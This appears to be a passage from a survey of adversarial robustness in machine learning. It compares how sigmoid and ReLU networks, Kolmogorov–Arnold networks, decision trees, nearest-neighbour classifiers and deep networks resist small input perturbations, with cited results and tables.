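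For example, a sigmoid unit with an input of 50 has a true slope of about 2 × 10⁻²², but a computer using 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1 and so computes a slope of exactly 0. If the attacker divides the unit's input by 10, the output only falls to 0.993, while the slope rises to a usable 0.0007. Brendel and Bethge did this by computing the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids, then feeding the resulting images to the original. For ReLU networks, where the saturation was in the softmax output, they scaled down the last layer instead.

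| Replica | Clean accuracy | Ordinary fast gradient sign | Corrected fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated sigmoid network | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| Saturated ReLU network | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The corrected attack still took only one step, so a stronger one might do more damage. Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code, so they don't claim to have broken the original networks. But their replicas reproduced the apparent robustness, and the defenders then had to show that the robustness of the original networks had some other cause.

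Nayebi and Ganguli also make an argument that masking doesn't affect. Saturated networks have a few very large weights and many near zero. For two classes with perpendicular weight vectors w₁ and w₂, the smallest ℓ∞ change that turns a typical example of the first class into the second is ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁. Concentrating the weights lowers the denominator, as in the earlier distance formula. In simulations with random weights from a standard family of distributions, concentrating them raised the necessary change by almost 40 per cent relative to the size of the input. With weights drawn from a saturated network's own distribution, the necessary change was up to 300 per cent larger than with an ordinary network's. The simulations used linear classifiers, so they don't show how much the weights protect a deep network. Brendel and Bethge's replicas had similarly concentrated weights, and the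 corrected attack still fooled them.

### Stepped inputs and changing winners

Making the input discrete can also interrupt small changes. Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces each pixel with a row of bits that record which thresholds its brightness exceeds. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a brightness of 0.37 sets the first three bits to 1 and the rest to 0, and changing it to 0.39 leaves the bits the same.

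But pixels close to a threshold change more than they would without the encoding. Suppose brightness is spread evenly and the attacker may raise each pixel by 0.03. About 30 per cent of the pixels then cross a threshold and jump by a full level of 0.1, so the average rise is still 0.03. If the next layer treats the levels as evenly spaced, an attacker can move its score about as far as without the encoding. Rounding therefore protects the nearly black-and-white digits of earlier sections, because most of their pixels are far from a threshold halfway between black and white, but it does little to protect photographs.

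The steps also mask the gradient by making it zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues got round this with a smooth approximation, as described in the first section.

A k-winners-take-all layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. Xiao and colleagues proposed it as a defence in 2019. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs the layer keeps, so the score jumps at a great many points. The gradient between jumps is nonzero, but it describes the score only over the short stretch before the next jump.

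An example with one feature, x, shows how misleading the slope can be. The score starts at 1 when x = 0 and rises with a slope of 1, but drops by 0.02 after every 0.01 increase in x. Overall, it falls by 1 for each unit of distance and reaches the decision boundary, at a score of 0, near x = 1. Because the slope is 1 everywhere except at the drops, a gradient attack that tries to lower the score moves left, away from the boundary. An attacker who compares scores at points 0.1 apart can see the downward trend. Tramèr and colleagues used this principle to defeat the design in 2020, estimating the slope from the network's scores at many nearby points.

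### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

The most recent candidate is the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which researchers introduced in 2024 as an alternative to ordinary layers. It takes its name from a theorem that any continuous function of many variables can be written using only sums and functions of one variable. A unit in a KAN computes

y_j = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ),

where each φᵢⱼ is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, whose shape the network learns. An ordinary weighted sum is the special case φᵢⱼ(x) = wᵢⱼx.

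KANs could be more robust if the splines learn to be flat where genuine inputs lie and to rise only in between, like the rounding step above, but the design doesn't ensure this. Small changes to many features can still add up, because a small ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can move y_j by about ε Σ |φ′ᵢⱼ(xᵢ)|. This is ε‖w‖₁ with the slopes of the splines in place of the weights.

*On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Alter, Lapid and Sipper, 2024) compares Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) with ordinary networks that have similar numbers of parameters. It reports that large KANs were markedly more resistant to attack, while small and medium ones had no consistent advantage. Small and medium fully connected KANs did worse than ordinary networks against iterative white-box attacks.

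Their tests were much broader than those of the RBF papers. They included several methods that only query the network, transferred inputs, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. One component of AutoAttack, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that work, so masked gradients can't stop it. That makes masking a less likely explanation for the large KANs' advantage, although none of the attacks was designed for splines. The networks compared also differ in shape as well as in type of unit. Because each connection in a KAN needs several parameters, the widest layer of the large fully connected KAN has 1,024 units, while the widest layer of its ordinary counterpart has 4,096.

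*KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports conflicting results from other, earlier tests. Ostanin and colleagues found a KAN less robust than an ordinary network on MNIST, while Dong and colleagues found KANs more robust on time series. In a test by Djosic and colleagues, an ordinary network did best against the one-step attack but was among the worst against the iterative attack, projected gradient descent. KANs built from Chebyshev polynomials or Fourier series did best against the iterative attack. This reversal is a reason to check whether that attack was working properly on those KANs.

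Meymani and Razavi-Far's benchmark covers three image classifiers that contain KAN layers. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a budget of 8/255 per colour value, projected gradient descent with 100 steps and three restarts cut the undefended models' accuracy to between 2.3 and 7.6 per cent. On the SVHN house numbers, it cut their accuracy to between 11.9 and 37.6 per cent. KAN layers alone clearly didn't make these models robust. The benchmark has no ordinary networks for comparison and doesn't use AutoAttack, so it can't show whether the KAN layers helped a little.

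The paper's results for the Carlini and Wagner attack are hard to accept. The attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and, as the paper describes it, sets no fixed limit on the size of that change. It should therefore succeed on almost every image, but it left the undefended models with accuracies of 24.5 to 27.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 60.7 to 72.1 per cent on SVHN. The attack evidently failed on many images, so these accuracies don't measure robustness.

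The certificates come from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a majority vote and calculates a safe ℓ2 distance from the share of votes. Meymani and Razavi-Far used 64 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Even a unanimous vote would support a distance of only about 0.42 at 95 per cent confidence, because a larger sample might include a few dissenting votes. The averages they report are all higher, ranging from 0.46 to 1.18. They appear to have treated the observed share of votes as the true probability, so these distances are estimates rather than proven guarantees.

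Adversarial training made far more difference than the choice among the three architectures. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under the same attack from 2.3 to 54.6 per cent in the model that did worst without it. The other two models reached 37.3 and 41.4 per cent with it. A 2025 study by Schumacher and colleagues, which Meymani and Razavi-Far also review, had a similar result. It proposed a KAN designed to give certificates, but a KAN with ordinary adversarial training performed better.

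## Do decision trees and nearest neighbours resist attack?

Ordinary decision trees resist attack poorly. On handwritten digits, ensembles of trees were easier to fool than linear classifiers, even though their boundaries are far more flexible and the attacker has no gradient to follow. Trees do much better if the learning algorithm chooses their splits to withstand the worst change an attacker could make to the input, and researchers can then prove how robust they are. The nearest-neighbour rule is harder to fool with inputs built for other models, but its robustness depends on how far apart the training examples of different classes are.

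### A boundary made of thresholds

Suppose a spam filter is a decision tree with one test, which labels a message legitimate if a certain feature is below 0.5 and spam otherwise. A spam message at 0.51 gets through if the attacker lowers the feature by just over 0.01. A gradient attack has no direction to follow on this tree, but an attacker who has the tree can read the threshold from it, and one who can only send test messages can find it with queries, as in Lowd and Meek's attack.

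Larger trees are not much harder to attack. Papernot and colleagues start at the leaf that gives the input its label and move up the tree until another branch contains a leaf with a different label. They change the features tested on the way to that leaf so that the input ends up there. On handwritten digits, this altered only a tiny share of the pixels, even though the method doesn't look for the smallest change.

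### Transfer between learning algorithms

Papernot and colleagues also tested whether inputs built to fool one learning algorithm fool others. They trained a deep network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same 50,000 digits. They then attacked each model and tried the altered digits on all five.

The decision tree was the easiest model to fool. Depending on which model the attack had targeted, the tree mislabelled 47.20 to 89.29 per cent of the altered digits, compared with 0.82 to 38.27 per cent for the deep network. Digits altered to fool logistic regression fooled the SVM 91.43 per cent of the time and the tree 87.42 per cent. The nearest-neighbour classifier was among the more resistant models. A vote among all five models still mislabelled up to 44.14 per cent of the altered digits.

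Although the tree was easy to fool, it was also the hardest model to copy. Papernot and colleagues trained deep networks as substitutes by querying each model. The substitutes agreed with the nearest-neighbour classifier on 82 to 86 per cent of test digits, but with the tree on only 49 to 63 per cent.

In a test of five models of each type, each trained on a separate set of 10,000 digits, more than 94 per cent of the altered digits transferred between logistic regression models and at least 49 per cent between deep networks. The rates were lower for trees and nearest neighbours. Altered digits probably transfer less between trees because the attack moves a few pixels just past one tree's thresholds, and another tree may have its thresholds elsewhere.

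The comparison between learning algorithms is not entirely fair, because the attacks differed in strength. The changes made to fool the tree were about a tenth as large, measured in ℓ1, as those made to fool the other models, so they were less likely to transfer. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) criticises earlier transfer studies, including this one, for ignoring the properties of the attacks.

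### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

Most practical systems combine many trees. A boosted ensemble adds the scores of small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it, while a random forest combines trees trained separately. In both, as in a single tree, the score is constant within each box of the input space. The smallest successful perturbation moves the input to the nearest box with a different label, but the number of boxes to search can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

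Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that even deciding whether any input gets a particular label is NP-complete. In practice, they could still find the smallest perturbation for common ensembles by turning the search into a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The programme works as follows:

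1. Each threshold test has a variable that records whether the altered input passes it. Constraints keep the answers consistent, so that an input below 0.3 is also below 0.5.
2. Each leaf has a variable that records whether the input reaches it. Exactly one leaf per tree must be active, and it must agree with the tests on its path.
3. The values of the active leaves must add up to a score that changes the label.
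4. The solver minimises the size of the perturbation. It can calculate this from the test answers, because the cheapest way to change an answer is to move the feature just past the threshold.

Kantchelian and colleagues trained several models to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s and attacked 100 test digits that all of them had labelled correctly. They measured the perturbations in ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 (the number of features changed). The boosted trees and the random forest had test errors of 0.25 and 0.20 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for two linear classifiers, but the tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool by all four measures.

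The comparison with the linear classifiers is conclusive because the distances are exact for both. An RBF SVM appeared hardest to fool, but Kantchelian and colleagues attacked it and a neural network only with approximate methods, which may have missed closer boundary points.

They then hardened the boosted trees by adversarial training. In each of 1,000 rounds, a fast approximate attack changed up to 28 pixels in every training digit, and the next tree learned from both the original and the altered digits. The hardened model had a test error of 0.20 per cent, and fooling it required changing more pixels than for any other model. However, it was easier to fool than the original trees when the changes were measured by ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance.

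The losses are more certain than the gain. The exact attack was too slow for the hardened model, so Kantchelian and colleagues used the smallest perturbation the solver had found after an hour. A longer search could only have found smaller ones, so the measured gain may be too large.

### Choosing splits for the worst case

An ordinary tree-building algorithm tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that best separates the classes. It pays no attention to how far the examples are from the threshold. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, changed this rule for an attacker who can move each feature by up to ε. For boosted trees, their algorithm scores each possible split in four steps:

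1. It sets aside the ambiguous examples, whose value for the feature is within ε of the threshold. The attacker can move these to either side but can't move any others across.
2. It calculates the ordinary score for four cases: no example moves, all the ambiguous examples go to the left, all go to the right, or they all swap sides.
3. It takes the lowest of the four scores as the robust score.
4. After doing this for every feature and threshold, it keeps the split with the highest robust score.

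For example, suppose a node contains five spam and five legitimate messages, and ε is 0.1. On feature A, all the legitimate messages are at 0.45 and all the spam is at 0.55. On feature B, four legitimate messages and one spam message are at 0.2, while four spam messages and one legitimate message are at 0.8. A split at 0.5 on either feature gives each side its most common label, and the split's score is the number of messages it labels correctly.

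An ordinary tree chooses feature A, which scores 10, over feature B, which scores 8. But all ten messages are ambiguous on feature A, and if the attacker moves them all to the same side, A's score falls to 5. None are ambiguous on feature B, so B's score stays at 8 and the robust rule chooses B.

The rule still underestimates the damage an attacker can do. The four cases don't cover every way of moving the ambiguous examples, because finding the worst way is NP-hard in general. The score is also calculated as if the two sides were labelled after the attack, but in a real attack the labels are already fixed. With fixed labels, swapping all the messages on feature A would make every label wrong, yet the rule gives this case a score of 10.

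Even so, the rule worked well on digits. For the 2s and 6s, it raised the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary from 0.064 to 0.315, measured with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack. Accuracy fell only from 99.8 to 99.7 per cent. The gains were often smaller on tabular data, where each column is a separate measurement. On cod-rna, a dataset with eight features, the average distance rose from 0.034 to 0.054 and accuracy fell from 96.5 to 88.0 per cent.

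For larger models, Chen and colleagues used a faster search that needs no gradient. On the ordinary trees for 2s and 6s, this search gave an average distance of 0.168, more than two and a half times the true distance. They report a fivefold improvement on all ten digits, from 0.072 to 0.373, but this result is less reliable because it comes from the search alone.

In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) also account for attacks when building trees. At each step of construction, they minimise a loss that accounts for evasion. They report that the resulting ensembles were accurate and almost unaffected by evasion attacks on three public datasets.

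### Trees with certificates

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, begin with decision stumps, which are trees with one test. An ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature independently, so the worst total score is the sum of each feature's worst score. To find each of these, the algorithm only has to check the intervals between thresholds that the attacker can reach.

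Suppose one stump adds 1 to the score if x₁ is at least 0.5 and subtracts 1 otherwise, while a second adds or subtracts 2 in the same way for x₂. The input (0.51, 0.8) has a score of 3. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reverse the first stump but not the second, so the lowest possible score is −1 + 2 = 1. The label is therefore safe, even though the input is only 0.01 from the first threshold.

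For an ensemble of larger trees, Andriushchenko and Hein add up the worst leaf values the attacker can reach in each tree. This sum is a lower bound on the score. It may be lower than any score the attacker can achieve, because one tree's worst leaf may require a feature to rise while another's requires it to fall. If the bound is still on the correct side of zero, it certifies that the attacker cannot change the label.

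Their training method adds each new tree to reduce this bound on the worst-case loss, and it accounts for the attack when choosing the leaf values. The table compares it with other ways of training boosted trees. Each cell gives the clean error, then the exact robust error.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
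| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7%, 81.0% | 0.0%, 27.0% | 0.7%, 13.1% | 0.7%, 6.6% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7%, 55.2% | 26.6%, 46.8% | 22.1%, 40.3% | 27.3%, 35.7% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 3.4%, 37.6% | 10.9%, 24.8% | 10.2%, 24.2% | 6.9%, 21.3% |
| MNIST 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 0.4%, 89.6% | 2.3%, 15.1% | 0.5%, 6.9% | 0.7%, 3.8% |

The first three datasets are tabular. Robust training helped on all of them, but on diabetes and cod-rna it also raised clean error by 3.5 to 5 percentage points, and more than a fifth of the inputs remained open to attack. Neither Andriushchenko and Hein nor Chen and colleagues tested linear classifiers or neural networks on these datasets, so the results don't show which kind of model is best for tabular data.

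The thresholds explain much of the improvement on digits. More than 80 per cent of MNIST pixels are entirely black or white. Ordinary trees often have thresholds close to 0 or 1, which a small change to such a pixel can cross. The robust trees have nearly all of theirs between 0.3 and 0.7, so an attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push a black or white pixel across them. In effect, each test rounds the pixel to black or white, which undoes the attack as described earlier.

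Andriushchenko and Hein also compared their trees with certified neural networks. They used images because research on the robustness of neural networks had no established tabular datasets. On all ten MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.3, the trees had a clean error of 2.68 per cent and a robust error of 12.46 per cent. The best network had a clean error of 1.66 per cent and a certified upper bound of 8.05 per cent on its robust error, but two other networks had higher bounds than the trees.

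On CIFAR-10 photographs with a budget of 8/255, the trees had a robust error of 74.69 per cent, compared with a bound of 67.96 per cent for the best network. Rounding gives photographs little protection. Andriushchenko and Hein think the small difference between trees and networks partly reflects how much accuracy networks lose when researchers train them for certificates.

Robust trees also take longer to train. In the worst case, training time grows with the square of the number of examples for Andriushchenko and Hein's method, but only slightly faster than the number of examples for ordinary boosting. Researchers are still studying training efficiency, as in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025).

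### A certificate for nearest neighbours

A classifier that uses only the single nearest neighbour has a simple certificate. Let the nearest example of the input's own class be at distance a, and the nearest example of any other class at distance b. Moving the input by t increases the first distance to at most a + t and reduces the second to at least b − t. The label can't change while a + t is less than b − t, so every perturbation is safe if

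t < (b − a) / 2.

If the distances are 3 and 1, the certified radius is 1. This works for any norm, provided the classifier and the budget use the same one.

The true distance to the boundary can be greater than the certificate. Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the example of its own class at (0, 1) and the other example at (3, 0). The certificate is again 1, but in ℓ2 the boundary between the two examples is about 1.26 away. The certificate is exact only when the attacker can move directly away from the example of the input's own class and directly towards the other at the same time.

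Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, calculate the exact distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. With a single nearest neighbour, each training example has a flat-sided cell containing all the points closer to it than to any other example. Their attack finds the point nearest to the input in every cell with a different label and chooses the closest of these points. It works the same way on a single decision tree, whose cells are boxes. With more neighbours or many trees, there are too many cells to check, so a faster version checks only those that contain nearby training examples with a different label.

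Attacks designed for other models can make nearest neighbours look much safer than they are. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared nearest neighbours with a robust neural network on MNIST. Perturbations with a budget of 0.5 reduced the network's accuracy to zero, but nearest neighbours still labelled 78 per cent of the same images correctly. Yet with that budget an attacker could turn every pixel mid-grey and make all digits identical, so no classifier could be robust. The paper also tried an attack that moves an image away from neighbours of its own class and towards those of other classes, and the altered images began to look like digits of those other classes.

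### How many neighbours are enough?

The number of neighbours k matters most where the classes overlap. Suppose a random 10 per cent of the messages in some region are spam. The chance that a point's three nearest training examples are all spam is 1 in 1,000. With enough training data, even a tiny area around a legitimate message contains thousands of separate groups of three, and at least one of them is almost certain to be all spam. An attacker who moves the message into the middle of that group changes its label.

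Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) prove in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that, for any fixed k, the distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, wherever both labels are possible and the probabilities vary continuously. Accuracy can remain fairly high. In the spam example, a single nearest neighbour gives the right label about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the Bayes classifier.

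Larger values of k average out such groups. If k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), for n examples with d features, the classifier becomes robust wherever the Bayes classifier is. Leaving constants aside, this is about 170 neighbours for 2,000 examples with two features and about 22,700 for 60,000 MNIST digits, far more than the number of examples of any one digit. Wang and colleagues consider such values too high for practical use and leave open whether a smaller k would be enough.

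### Removing examples that are too close

Wang and colleagues therefore kept using a single nearest neighbour but changed the training set. Their method keeps examples whose labels clearly agree with those of nearby examples, then removes as few of the others as possible so that no two remaining examples with different labels are within a chosen distance of each other.

Wang and colleagues tested it on an artificial dataset with two features, on abalone shellfish described by seven measurements, and on handwritten 1s and 7s. On the first two, it was more accurate under white-box attack than the ordinary rule at every budget, and than versions that added attacked examples to the training set. On the digits, it was slightly less accurate at small budgets and more accurate at large ones. They expected this, because 2,000 digits are very few for 784 features.

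Their results are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, since they used approximate attacks and no certificates. Their most direct attack was meant to move an input straight towards the nearest example with a different label. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, which would move the input away from that example.)

Yang and colleagues use a simpler rule called adversarial pruning. It removes as few examples as possible so that any two remaining examples with different labels are at least 2r apart, where r is the attack budget. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm can find the examples to remove efficiently. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but an approximate solution still separates the classes, though it removes more examples than necessary.

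After pruning, the remaining examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. If an input is at distance a from a remaining example of its own class, it is therefore at least 2r − a from any remaining example of another class. The nearest-neighbour certificate then gives a radius of at least half of (2r − a) − a, which is r − a. If r is 0.3 and a is 0.1, no perturbation shorter than 0.2 can change the prediction. But if the nearest remaining example of the right class is more than r away, as can easily happen with thousands of features, pruning guarantees nothing for that input.

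The robustness of Wang and colleagues' method approaches that of the Bayes classifier, which may not be very robust. Adversarial pruning aims instead for the classifier with the lowest robust error for a budget of r. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that, with enough data, pruning leads to this classifier for nearest neighbours and some kernel classifiers.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, pruning consistently made nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests more robust, and on several datasets it worked better than adversarial training. Pruning guarantees less for trees, however, because two examples that are far apart on one feature may be almost equal on another, and an ordinary tree can still split them on the second.

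## Are deep networks vulnerable because they are too linear?

Linearity explains only part of deep networks' vulnerability. Ordinary deep networks are close enough to linear near each input that a single gradient step usually fools them. But they also curve, and attacks that take many steps exploit the curvature to fool them almost every time. The networks that resist attack best are flatter and straighter around the data than ordinary ones. Two other explanations attribute the vulnerability to the features a network learns. If either is right, a different boundary helps only if it changes which features the network uses.

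### Pockets of error

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, suspected the opposite of linearity. They looked for a small perturbation r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l, by minimising

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. On AlexNet, a deep network that classifies photographs, the average change per pixel was about 0.0065 (as a root mean square). Random noise was far less effective. Digits with so much noise that people could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time.

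Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the functions these networks compute are "fairly discontinuous". They suggested that adversarial inputs occupy tiny pockets, which are too rare for a test set to contain any. Yet they thought the pockets were scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image, just as there is a rational number near every real number. Tanay and Griffin object that this doesn't explain why training would create such pockets. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that the networks' high non-linearity made them possible.

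Their results on handwritten digits also count against non-linearity as the cause. Making a linear softmax classifier mislabel every training digit took an average change of 0.062 per pixel, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers each. The networks made far fewer errors on unaltered digits but were about as easy to fool as the linear classifier.

### The linear reply

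Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Developers choose nearly linear components because these make networks easier to train. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. If the whole network is nearly linear around an input, many small changes to the pixels add up as they do in a linear classifier.

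Their main evidence is the success of the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear around each input. As reported earlier, one such step made a maxout network mislabel 89.4 per cent of handwritten digits. They also moved a handwritten 4 along the attack direction and recorded the network's score for each class. The scores changed nearly linearly with step size, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial inputs lie in tiny pockets.

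Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for the maxout network and an RBF network. This much agreement with a linear classifier would be surprising if each network had its own irregular pockets of error. Averaging twelve maxout networks didn't remove the errors, as an attack on the whole group still succeeded on 91.1 per cent of digits.

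This evidence shows that the slope near an input is often steep enough for an attacker to use. A single step can also succeed on a curved function, so the evidence doesn't show that the network is linear over the whole perturbation budget.

### Why 17.9 per cent is not a robust error rate

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a larger maxout network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on digits altered by the one-step attack. This lowered its error under that attack to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error between 86 and 91 per cent, so the direction of the training perturbations mattered.

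But the test used the same single-step attack that the new network had trained against. The network also showed a known symptom of gradient masking. It misclassified 19.6 per cent of digits altered to fool the original network, a slightly higher rate than for digits altered using its own gradient.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that such training can fail badly. They trained wide residual networks, a common type of deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 photographs with a budget of 8/255 and varied the number of attack steps. They then tested the networks with a much stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn.

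| Attack steps in training | Accuracy under the strong attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 45.9% | 87.7% |
| 8 | 46.0% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 46.1% | 86.8% |

After training with one or two steps, the loss was extremely non-linear around the images, so its slope was a poor guide for short attacks. The maxout digit network may have been more robust than these networks, since nearly black-and-white digits are easier to protect. However, its 17.9 per cent error applies only to the one-step attack.

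Newer single-step methods can fail in the same way. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the single-step method N-FGSM performs almost as well as multi-step training on CIFAR-100 at smaller budgets. At the largest budget, its accuracy under AutoAttack is zero, compared with 4.13 per cent for multi-step training.

### Robust networks are straighter near the data

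In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that more linear networks were more robust, the opposite of what we would expect if excess linearity made networks vulnerable. They took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 or the SVHN house numbers and trained them a little longer on adversarial inputs. This greatly reduced the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the input varies. Cross-sections of the decision boundary also looked flatter.

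The extra training also narrowed the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. With a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, a one-step attack left the original network with an accuracy of 38.0 per cent, while projected gradient descent with 20 steps left it with 0.2 per cent. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0 and 56.9 per cent. Following the curvature of the loss therefore helped an attacker greatly against the original network but very little against the robust one.

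Lower curvature might only be a side effect of adversarial training. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, without training on the loss at attacked inputs. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖²,

where z is a step of length 1 in the direction of the gradient's signs and h sets how far apart the two gradients are. With a budget of 8/255, the penalty raised a wide residual network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 0.0 to 41.4 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for adversarial training. On a smaller network, CURE reached 36.3 per cent and adversarial training 43.7 per cent.

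Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the gain. Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered the larger network's accuracy only to 41.1 per cent, and a gradient-free attack lowered it less. Reducing curvature therefore accounts for much, though not all, of the benefit of adversarial training on these networks.

Qin and colleagues penalised departures from a straight line over the whole perturbation budget. Their measure is

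γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇loss(x)|,

the largest error an attacker could find in a linear prediction of the loss. Their method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), penalises both this error and the change in loss that the gradient predicts at the same point. The next table compares it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using the same type of network and a budget of 8/255. The weaker attack takes 20 gradient-sign steps, and the stronger one aims at each wrong class in turn.

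| Training method | Clean accuracy | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training scores highest under the weaker attack and LLR under the stronger one. LLR's lead is small. A published TRADES network with a somewhat different shape scored 52.58 per cent in the same test.

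On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, LLR reached 47.0 per cent and adversarial training 39.7 per cent. LLR used two attack steps per training update instead of 30, which cut the training time from 36 hours to 7. The attack that targets each wrong class was too slow to run on a thousand classes, so the accuracy figures come from a weaker attack on 1,000 images and may be somewhat high.

### Slope and curvature

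A simple bound reconciles the two findings. Let g be the fastest rate at which the loss at x can change per unit of perturbation, and let ν be the greatest curvature within the budget. Then

change in loss ≤ gε + ½νε².

With a slope of 2, a curvature of 10 and a budget of 0.1, the loss can change by at most 0.25, of which the slope contributes 0.2 and the curvature 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation concerns the slope, since many small changes to the input can together raise the loss a lot where the slope is steep. CURE reduces the curvature, while LLR penalises both the slope and the departure from a straight line.

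Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turn this relation into a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If the loss at x can rise by c before the label changes, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes it has a length of at least

(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

For the same slope and curvature, with c = 0.25, this gives a guaranteed distance of 0.1. Removing all the curvature would raise it to 0.125, and halving the slope would raise it to about 0.145. Slope matters more here because the budget is small. The curvature term grows with the square of the budget and equals the slope term at ε = 0.4. A network can therefore be both too steep and too curved, and reducing its curvature helps only if its slope doesn't rise too much.

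A robust function can separate the disc and the ring from the first section. Suppose the score stays at −1 up to radius 1.5, rises steadily to 1 at radius 2.5, and then stays there, so that it changes only in the gap between the classes. No perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes the score of any disc or ring point, because the slope and curvature are zero that close to the data. A single linear function can't do this, as an earlier section explained.

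This score is non-linear overall but exactly linear near each example. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* proposes penalising a bound on curvature over the whole input space. This is stricter than this case requires, because it also limits how sharply the score can bend between the classes.

A model with a flat decision boundary can still have a curved loss. The boundary of logistic regression is a plane, but its loss has curvature p(1 − p)‖w‖₂² along the weight vector, where p is the probability the model gives to one class. A curvature penalty can therefore work partly by discouraging large weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that a small slope may be due to gradient masking.

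Smoother components may also help robustness carry over to new images. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but not on new ones.

### Predictive but fragile features

Slope and curvature describe how the loss changes around an input, but not why training produces a function that changes so quickly there. One explanation is the tilted boundaries described in an earlier section. Another is that the fragile patterns help to predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average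 of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average is still positive when an attacker makes y·f(x + δ) as low as they can for each input, where δ is the attacker's change to the input.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, including fragile ones that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn from such features alone:

1. They slightly altered each training image so that an ordinary network gave it a different label t.
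2. They relabelled the image as t, so that a person would consider almost every label in the new training set wrong.
3. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes training a new network on images that had been perturbed so that an existing network assigned them to a target class t, and then labelled t. When t was chosen at random, the new network labelled 63.3 per cent of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after ordinary training and 10 per cent for guessing. When t depended on the original class, so that the visible content of the training images consistently pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify genuine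 images.

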